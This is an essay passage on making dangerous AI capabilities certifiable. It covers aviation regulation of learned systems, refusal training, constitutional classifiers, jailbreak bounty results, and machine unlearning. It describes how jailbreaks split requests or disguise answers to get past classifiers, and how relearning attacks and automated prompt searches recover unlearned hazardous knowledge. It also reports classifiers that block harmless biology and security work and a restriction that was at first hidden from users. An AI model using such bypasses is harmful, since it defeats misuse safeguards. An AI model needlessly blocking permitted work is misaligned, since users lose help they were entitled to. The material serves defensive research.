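| Developers trained the network on examples with known answers and then froze it | Each image comes with the correct position and angle | Developers can freeze it, but many requests have no single correct answer |
| A filter rejects inputs unlike the training data | The inputs are runway images from a fixed camera | The training data covers so many subjects that the filter has little to reject |
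| Engineers can describe the operating conditions | Runways, weather and light | Any request from any user |
| Later systems can catch a bad output | They compare pairs of numbers | Somebody or something has to judge free text |

Paul and colleagues also require the training data to include all known "non-adversarial" variations in the input. That is reasonable for a camera pointed at a runway, but adversarial inputs are the main concern with a suppressed capability, because users may search for a prompt that restores it.

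### What regulators ask of learned systems

The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, and learning AI, which continues to change. It treats learning AI as a research topic. For learned AI, it expects its existing regulations to be adequate, because they already require equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. But its software guidance is not adequate, and it wants new methods of showing compliance.

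The FAA admits that engineers checking a neural network for unintended behaviour may be unable to carry out a standard analysis of the ways a component can fail and the effects of each. It says a network's anomalous behaviour may not be "even identifiable". The agency suggests extensive stress testing of the network, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft. It also proposes research into run-time assurance, in which a monitor keeps a network's output within preset limits and a second system can take over. It advises companies to start with functions whose failure would do little harm and work up from there.

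EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, named the absence of "unintended behaviour" as one of the main challenges in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, which it described as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the system's intended domain lie, what people should not use it for, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. An applicant with a runway camera can answer these questions, but the developer of a general assistant would struggle with the one about boundaries.

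EASA was still developing its formal rules in late 2026. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, describing them as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's trade news report *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. EASA (2026) also released a third version of its technical guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers automation that operates without a person present.

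The joint industry standard is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a committee in 2019 to write guidance on developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026 as ED-324 and ARP6983. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

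Large language models have only a marginal place in this work. The FAA discusses them as tools for developing software and reviewing documents, and warns that they can generate false material. EASA left them out of its 2024 guidance and said it would consider them later. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA listed them among emerging technologies for discussion. None of the eight documents on EUROCAE's list names them in its title. The specifications that EASA proposed in 2025 cover data-driven AI, which could in principle include language models, but including them would fall far short of providing a method for certifying one.

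### Whether learning or generality is the obstacle

This activity counts against the strictest version of the sceptical view, because regulators would have little reason to develop guidance for learned systems if learning alone ruled out certification. Aviation companies have practical reasons to want such systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point to tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. The FAA notes that the latest collision avoidance standards have already replaced algorithms built around set scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

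Regulators have not finished working out how to approve neural networks, however. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical fixed systems might be possible in three to five years. Regulators appear willing to accept a network with a narrow job and frozen weights, inside a system that checks its inputs and outputs.

With such a system, the developer shows that the surrounding system would stop any unwanted functions in the network from causing serious harm, not that the network has none. A runway network may contain unintended functions, but its only outputs are two numbers, which another system can compare with limits. A language model's 200-token answer, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, can take about 10⁹⁴⁰ forms, and no numerical limit separates the harmful ones from the rest. The objection therefore applies more to general-purpose systems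 than to learned systems as a whole.

Generality also depends partly on how a developer uses the model. EASA's 2024 guidance gives the example of an assistant that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. Suppose a developer built this assistant on a foundation model and let only frequencies from an approved list reach the pilot. The model could still suggest the wrong frequency, but any knowledge it retained about nerve agents would be harmless in that cockpit.

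Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reply that the developer had taken on unnecessary risks. They warn that commercial foundation models have supply-chain weaknesses, since outsiders may be able to tamper with the training data or weights. A small network built for radio frequencies would give an attacker fewer openings and be easier to test. The restriction also removes most of a foundation model's value.

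A general assistant behind an API has to produce free text, so its provider needs a way to judge that text before it reaches the user. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a surrounding system.

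## The view that blocking access to a capability is enough

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can leave a dangerous capability in the model and control who uses it. Supporters can cite avionics as a precedent, since every cockpit display in the earlier example contains the terrain overlay, with a barrier controlling access to it.

The best reason to leave a capability in a model is that some people need it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it, and the maintainers have since fixed it. If Anthropic had removed this skill, attackers could not have misused it, but the maintainers would not have benefited from it either.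 Medicine has similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

A barrier is also easier to adjust than a model. In August 2026, two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic relaxed the model's limits on biology by retraining the smaller system that screens requests. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

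Removal also may not last, because a capable model may work out hazardous knowledge again from harmless facts, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. They consider controls on the deployed system the best protection against this. A filter on the model's output can catch a dangerous answer whether the model memorised or derived it.

### Training a model to refuse

The innermost barrier is the model's own tendency to refuse. To train it, developers collect requests that the model should decline, pair each with a suitable refusal, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. This adjusts the weights so that the refusal becomes more probable when the model is given the request. Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

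Next, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. In a common version, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If a refusal scores two points more than a harmful answer, the predicted probability that a person prefers the refusal is about 88%. The developer then has the model answer many more requests and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually also penalizes moving too far from the starting model, which helps preserve its general skills.

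Both steps judge the model by its answers. Once the model reliably refuses a question about a pathogen, the training puts no further pressure on what it knows about pathogens, and the penalty discourages any large change. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that preference training at best suppresses a capability. Researchers have undone refusals in open-weight models with small changes to the weights.

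Refusals are also unreliable even when users can only send prompts. The model has to generalise from its training examples, so it may answer a dangerous request that looks unlike them and refuse a harmless one that looks similar. When Anthropic tested Claude against advanced jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, the model's own training stopped only 14% of them.

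### Hard limits as a separate goal

Refusal training is part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow people's intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that controlling capabilities should be a separate goal. Under alignment, whether an answer is good depends on the context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context. For example, the model would not give detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, whatever explanation the user offered.

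The distinction matters because a team that treats dangerous capabilities as an alignment problem will mostly look to training, while a team that treats controlling them as a separate goal can also intervene in the data before training and in the deployed system afterwards. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that most of the performance models lose in safety training may come from restricting capabilities, and little from teaching the model to follow instructions. Excessive refusals are consistent with this, but developers usually do both kinds of training together, which makes their effects on performance hard to separate.

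Siddiqui and colleagues answer the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no further limits by arguing that alignment can fail, and that a hard limit is useful when it does. This is persuasive for pathogens, but less so for computer security, where the same work can be criminal or part of someone's job. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as fixing known flaws. The high-risk dual-use category includes breaking into a system to test it, which is legitimate if the owner has authorised it.

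A limit that ignored context would block the defenders whose needs are the best argument for keeping the capability. Vetting users takes context into account, but relies on evidence of who they are rather than on what they type into the prompt.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

A classifier here is a separate AI system that reads the conversation and estimates whether it is harmful. Anthropic trains its "constitutional" classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The first generation, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

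*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past constitutional classifiers in two ways, by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless and by having the model disguise its answer. Such attacks also make the model less useful. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attack scores worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a third attack that lowers the score even less.

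Their solution was to judge each answer together with its prompt, as the model writes. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so they added a lighter first check, a linear probe. As a model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. If the score is high enough, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

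In a month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic used several kinds of barrier for its most capable models in 2026. In April it gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model to the public.

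On June 9, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the security safeguards lifted, went to existing partners. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detected any of these, the user was notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Routing is less frustrating than a refusal, but the user still gets whatever help the older model will give, so the provider has to be confident about that model too.

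Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling the users affected. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong trade-off and that it would make the restriction visible. When a limit is hidden, people testing the model can't tell whether it lacks a skill or a safeguard is blocking it.

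Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the researchers' technique.

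Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. In a statement at the time, it objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases by leading developers. The two sides had no agreed threshold for settling the matter, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain about this gap.

Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The first score depends on what other tools are available. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would now get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects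 that flaw. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for misuse, where the concern is what an attacker gains, although an aircraft's requirements don't loosen because other aircraft have the same fault.

By October, Anthropic had a formal system for vetting security professionals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and need a government-issued photo ID. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 approved users each. The highest is for testing critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Some uses, such as extortion, remain banned for everyone. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)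 reports that the leading developers are converging on selective access.

The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names refer to one underlying model and that organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

### How often the classifiers fail

The most detailed published figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who paid people to attack four versions of the system. Participants had to find one strategy that got answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

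| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

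These rates are very low, but an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that produced a complete answer to only one question would not appear in the table, yet that answer could violate a requirement that the model never give any user a working method for making a listed agent.

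The numbers are also too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers making 198,000 independent attempts would find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The paid participants also missed some vulnerabilities. Expert testers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a subject, for the version with two classifiers.

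The new design seems to account for little of the drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, that Anthropic emphasises in its announcement. In the team's measurements, the older design refused only 0.073% of queries.

Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing under a bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the information that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a provider can also close the account of someone who keeps trying.

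Some harmless requests are blocked by design, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. After the August update, it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not rely on it for drug development. Anthropic then gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin for security requests because the model was more capable. Approved members of the verification programme still have some requests blocked by mistake.

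The figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 includes both correct and mistaken diversions. It looks much worse than 0.05% of queries partly because it covers whole subjects and partly because a long session gives a classifier many chances to trigger.

### Layers of protection

Safety engineers rarely expect a single barrier to be perfect. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to argue that an AI system as a whole is acceptably safe. Evidence about a general-purpose model and its guardrails is only one part of that argument. Another part covers the system around the model, including controls such as redundancy, diversity, monitoring and human oversight.

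Habli and colleagues also argue that a model can't cause harm on its own. Someone has to want to build a weapon and have the resources to use what the model tells them. This supports the case for blocking access, because a provider can intervene at several points between the model's knowledge and the harm. Anthropic similarly describes its safeguards as layers that are each imperfect but together make misuse very difficult. They include refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of how people have used the model.

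In the first-generation results, 860 of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts got past the model's own training, and only 44 succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that reached them. If a third layer also stopped 95% of the attacks that reached it, about two attempts in 1,000 would succeed.

That calculation assumes the third layer doesn't tend to miss the same attacks as the others. Cunningham and colleagues tested this and found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is good evidence of diversity, although the probe learned from labels produced by another of Anthropic's classifiers. Attackers also weaken the assumption because, unlike random hardware faults, they can keep changing a prompt until it gets past every layer at once.

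### Comparing these barriers with the one in the cockpit

The check that controls access to the terrain overlay is a few lines of code, which engineers can read and test as rigorously as its function requires. A classifier is a trained network, and the second one in Anthropic's system is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the sceptics' objections to verifying a language model also apply to the classifier. Its job is much narrower, since it only has to produce a score, and developers can measure its errors, but it still has to judge any text a user might write.

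A classifier also differs from an overlay that is off because the model behind it still runs. The model may start writing a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and the probe can work only while the model is running. To an avionics engineer, this arrangement would be a monitor on a working function, closer to the run-time assurance that the FAA wants to study than to deactivated code.

Barriers of this kind also change often. Anthropic retrained its security classifier in June and its biology classifier in August. DO-178C would require new verification after each change. Retraining a classifier to allow more questions about laboratory results could also alter its response to an unrelated prompt, and nobody could rule this out by reading the weights.

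A fixed access rule in ordinary code comes much closer to the avionics barrier. In the developer version of the verification programme, a workspace gets special access only if an administrator has switched it on, the organisation is within its user limit and the workspace meets the security requirements. Because the three conditions are joined by "and", four tests are enough for MC/DC: one with all three true, and three with a different condition false each time. Engineers could verify this rule to any level in DO-178C. It would still fail to stop a vetted user who misused the access or an intruder who stole an account, but those are familiar security problems.

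However, the rule controls who may use the model, not what they may use it for. In April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, a rule like this could keep all of that model's capabilities from outsiders, both dangerous and harmless. Once the public could use Fable 5, the classifiers had to separate dangerous requests from the rest.

Ordinary code can give firmer guarantees about actions. Siddiqui and colleagues describe systems that label information as trusted or untrusted and track which of it influenced the model's output. Such a system could refuse to let a model operate a bank account if untrusted material had influenced the request. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct, and the tracking can take more computation than generating the answer. Blocking actions also doesn't help when the text the model writes is itself dangerous.

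These barriers all stop working once the weights are released or stolen. A developer could instead confine the capability to one module and release the model without that module, but the capability has to be confined during training. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control over the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models.

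## The view that a learned capability can be removed after training

A developer who expects a model's weights to get out needs to remove the capability itself. Supporters of unlearning believe that a short period of further training can remove it from a finished model. Their main argument is cost, since few developers could afford to repeat pretraining whenever someone found a problem in the data. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) took about four minutes on a single chip to make a model unlearn 112 facts about hazardous biology.

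The other argument is that a developer can filter the training data only for hazards that somebody foresaw, and requests to delete personal data usually arrive after training. Ren and colleagues point to Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have such data erased. Filtering also requires judging every document in the training data, whereas standard unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data in the experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025).

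These arguments are stronger for facts than for skills, and nearly all the evidence on unlearning concerns facts. Unlearning starts from a forget set, and some capabilities don't have one. For example, a forget set for Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software would include much of the coding and reasoning that make the model useful.

### How the main methods change a model

A language model with weights θ assigns a probability π_θ(x) to any text x. Ordinary training raises log π_θ(x) for the training texts. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, by adjusting the weights to minimise

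L = average of log π_θ(x) over the forget set.

A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely, and the model can end up writing nonsense on every subject. Developers therefore usually add a second term and minimise L_forget + λL_retain, where L_retain measures how badly the model does on the retain set and λ sets the weight of that term. In the version called gradient difference, L_retain is the ordinary training loss.

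Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Its loss is

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r), with r = π_θ(x)/π_ref(x).

Here π_ref is the probability under the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a setting that the developer chooses. The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r = 1 and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, once the model assigns a text a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the text has little further effect on training.

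RMU, the method that produced the unlearned Zephyr model described earlier, works on the activations inside the network. Let h(t) be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads token t, u a random vector and c a scale. RMU minimises

L = average of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set,

and a second term keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values. When a forgotten subject comes up, the later layers receive something close to random input, which is probably why RMU models often reply with gibberish.

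MLP Breaking, which Sondej and Yang introduced, targets the parts of the network that seem to store most facts. These are the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small dense networks that process one token at a time. If h(t) is an MLP's current output and h₀(t) its original output, the loss is

L = average of Σ max(0, ⟨h(t), h₀(t)⟩/‖h₀(t)‖²).

The fraction is 1 if the output hasn't changed and 0 if the new output is at right angles to the old one. Training stops at 0 because the maximum turns negative values into 0. An earlier method used the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, which training can also reduce by adding a large irrelevant vector. Sondej and Yang found that this did more damage to the rest of the model.

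Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal. But when other researchers tried to restore the unlearned knowledge, gradient ascent and NPO were no better than RMU at preventing its recovery.

### A test for information that stayed behind

An ordinary relearning attack is hard to interpret, because retraining a model on the forgotten material also teaches it that material. If the model's score recovers after 500 examples, the model may have kept the knowledge all along or may have learned it from the examples.

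Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate the two. Their test has four steps:

1. Divide the forget set at random into two parts, T and V, made up of facts so unrelated that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V.
2. Unlearn both parts.
3. Retrain the model on T alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose V includes the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, and T consists of the dates of other events, none of which reveals it. If the model gives the correct year after step 3, the year must have been in the weights throughout. Retraining on T can bring it back because the unlearning targeted T and V together, so whatever blocked the model from using the facts in T probably also blocked those in V.

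Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the trained weights θ after unlearning. The information is gone only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0. For example, if unlearning has removed the year an organization was founded, the resulting weights would look the same even if the year had been different, apart from random variation.

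They tested Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. After retraining on T, every unlearned model was at least 88% as accurate on V as the original model after the same retraining.

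Later papers still quote the 88% recovery rate, which is a raw ratio of two scores on a four-option test. A model that only guessed would therefore have a recovery rate above zero. If the original model answered 60% of the questions correctly, guessing would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then correspond to about 79% of the score above chance, which still means most of the information stayed.

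The figure also describes methods available in 2024, and those methods have done no better in later tests. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B raised WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Some of the other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour. *BLADE* (2026) presents a newer method, but it too became less effective when its developers retrained the model on the forget set. Progress has come instead from two groups that used Deeb and Roger's test to work out why unlearning fails.

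The test is better at detecting failed removal than at confirming successful removal. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on T might leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case of this kind by training a model to conceal some invented birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected fairly selective hiding, although they caution that natural examples may differ. It can't be applied to a skill like programming, because nobody can divide programming into two unrelated halves.

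They also found that recently added knowledge is easier to unlearn. When they taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied gradient difference or wrong answers, less than 35% of the accuracy came back. Many papers use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers have to teach a model about these authors before it can forget them, so results on TOFU may make a method look more robust than it would be against knowledge from pretraining.

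### Getting the knowledge back with prompts

The evidence is more mixed for a user who can only send prompts. Jang and colleagues, who defeated ELM with Hindi filler text, also trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' activations. The probes got nothing useful from the RMU model, but with ELM, the filler text made the answer readable again.

RMU therefore resists rewording and probes, but not retraining. These results are compatible because a probe can detect only what the network computes for a given prompt, and the weights may hold more than that. Jang and colleagues also found that four of the methods that resisted their prompts had lowered the model's score on a general test, so some of that resistance may just be the result of damage to the model.

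An automated search recovers more forgotten answers than a fixed list of prompts does. *REBEL*, by Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), uses one language model to rewrite a question many times, scores each version by how close the reply comes to the forgotten answer, and carries the best versions into the next round. The full search allows 4,220 prompts over five rounds. The team ran it on 100 WMDP biology questions against six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

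| Unlearning method | Correct with the plain question | Correct after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 32% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 85% |
| "I don't know" as a preferred answer | 28% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 33% |
| Gradient difference | 21% | 31% |

The plain scores are all near chance, so someone relying on them would have concluded that all six methods worked. The scores also can't be used to rank the methods. On WMDP, NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, had similar scores and relearning curves, but the search recovered almost twice as much from NPO. On TOFU, it recovered more from SimNPO (60%) than from NPO (36%).

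The 93% probably overstates what an attacker could learn, though. The model that rewrites the questions has the correct answer, and on the multiple-choice test it also receives the probability that the target model assigns to each option. With thousands of attempts, it might find wording that nudges the target model towards the correct letter whether or not that model has learned the material. Testing a model that had never learned the material would show how often this happens, but Rybak and colleagues don't report such a control in their main results. The low figures for SimNPO and gradient difference suggest that the search can't steer every model to the correct answer. A real attacker would not have the answer and would need some other way of recognising it.

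Prompts are still the weaker threat. In tests on TOFU, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning attacks substantially more aggressive than prompt-based ones.

### Harmless training data

An unlearned model can also recover forgotten material by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes it on its own harmless documents. Earlier research suggested that this happens mainly when the new data are on a related topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran those experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and found two flaws. The related datasets were often larger, so the models had trained on them for longer, and the earlier studies measured recovery at a fixed point, although it rises and falls during training. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalized the amount of training and compared the highest recovery in each run, most of the difference between related and unrelated data disappeared.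 In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as text about wizards.

They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. They made a version of Llama-2-7B trained on the TOFU authors unlearn ten of them. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set covered the same ten authors but asked other things, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the target questions.

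The second set restored far more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining the model on other questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though those questions could contain the authors' names. Retraining on the questions about strangers restored names within a few steps. The same pattern appeared with NPO and with a third method, SCRUB, where the similar questions restored the forgotten names completely.

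A likely explanation is that unlearning had mainly trained the model not to complete sentences of the form "The author's full name is ...". Training it on that form with other people's names reversed this effect, and the model still had the old names. This may also have contributed to Deeb and Roger's results, since T and V had the same multiple-choice format. Their conclusion would still hold, because the format could not have given the model the dates.

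Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence structures before unlearning. In their tests, this reduced accidental recovery, made forgetting faster and did less harm to the rest of the model. The evidence comes mainly from the TOFU benchmark, which uses recently taught facts and rigid question formats, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge a model picked up from varied text in pretraining.

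### Why retraining restores so much

Sondej and Yang trace the problem to what unlearning changes. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways. It could lose the fact, but it could also lose what it has learned about the word "capital" or about how such sentences end. They compared the weight changes that different facts produce in a small Llama model and found that unlearning the Paris sentence also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly as against the Paris sentence itself.

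Retraining quickly repairs this general damage because an attacker's training data also use words like "capital", and the repair brings back the fact. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found a sharp threshold at a 0.1% rise in the model's loss on the retain set. Forgetting that happened before this point survived a later attack, while forgetting after it was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had allowed accuracy on the retain set to drop by up to 5%, which would explain why so little of their unlearning lasted.

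The remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters each change before applying it to the weights. The change to a layer is the product of two vectors, the incoming activations and a gradient that gives the direction in which the output should move. CIR finds the most common directions in each using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. It then removes the average and the leading directions (24 for activations and 36 for gradients), so the remainder is more specific to the fact.

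Sondej and Yang report that, on biology questions, CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method. The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier method barely lowered accuracy at all. Accuracy could fall only about 40 points before reaching chance, so the earlier method lowered it by at most about half a point.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, ranked their directions by variance, and tracked movement along each one during unlearning and retraining. A few directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Movement along the low-variance directions was smaller but lasted longer.

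Their theoretical model predicts this pattern. If σ² is the variance along a direction, then after n steps of retraining the share of the movement that has been reversed is roughly

R = 1 − e^(−cσ²n),

where c is a constant. Suppose retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction in 10 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 2% in 10 steps, and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%. The high-variance directions represent things that many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, so almost any related training text pushes them back. This would also account for the effect of sentence form that Yoon and colleagues found.

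The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly for small changes to its weights. This approximation is useful for a short attack but less dependable for a long one.

### Changing the directions that retraining neglects

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, ignores the high-variance directions when it calculates the loss. Let v₀ be the direction of the average activation and v₁, v₂ and so on the leading principal components. MCU replaces the activations h with

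P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩v_k, summed from k = 0 to K − 1.

MCU then applies RMU or MLP Breaking to P(h). With MLP Breaking, training can reduce the loss only by changing the part of the output outside the K main directions. MCU combines easily with CIR because MCU changes what the loss measures and CIR filters the resulting weight changes.

Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's test on 203 WMDP questions about computer security, with 80% of them in T. Their score is the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the correct answer, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6, or 32.6 points above chance. RMU lowered the score to 28.7, or 3.7 points above chance. Retraining on T raised it to 54.6, or 29.6 points above chance, which is about 91% of the original model's margin.

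The table gives the same calculation for other methods. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, on which the original model scored 65.1.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Share of original above-chance score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 98% | 61.3 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 98% | 60.6 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% | 61.8 |
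| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 83% | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 37% | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 20% | 64.7 |

The drop from 91% to 20% in two years is a large improvement, and the model lost almost none of its general knowledge, whereas RMU had lowered its MMLU score by more than 12 points. The same combination left only about 4% of the above-chance score on the biology questions and 14% on a set of historical dates.

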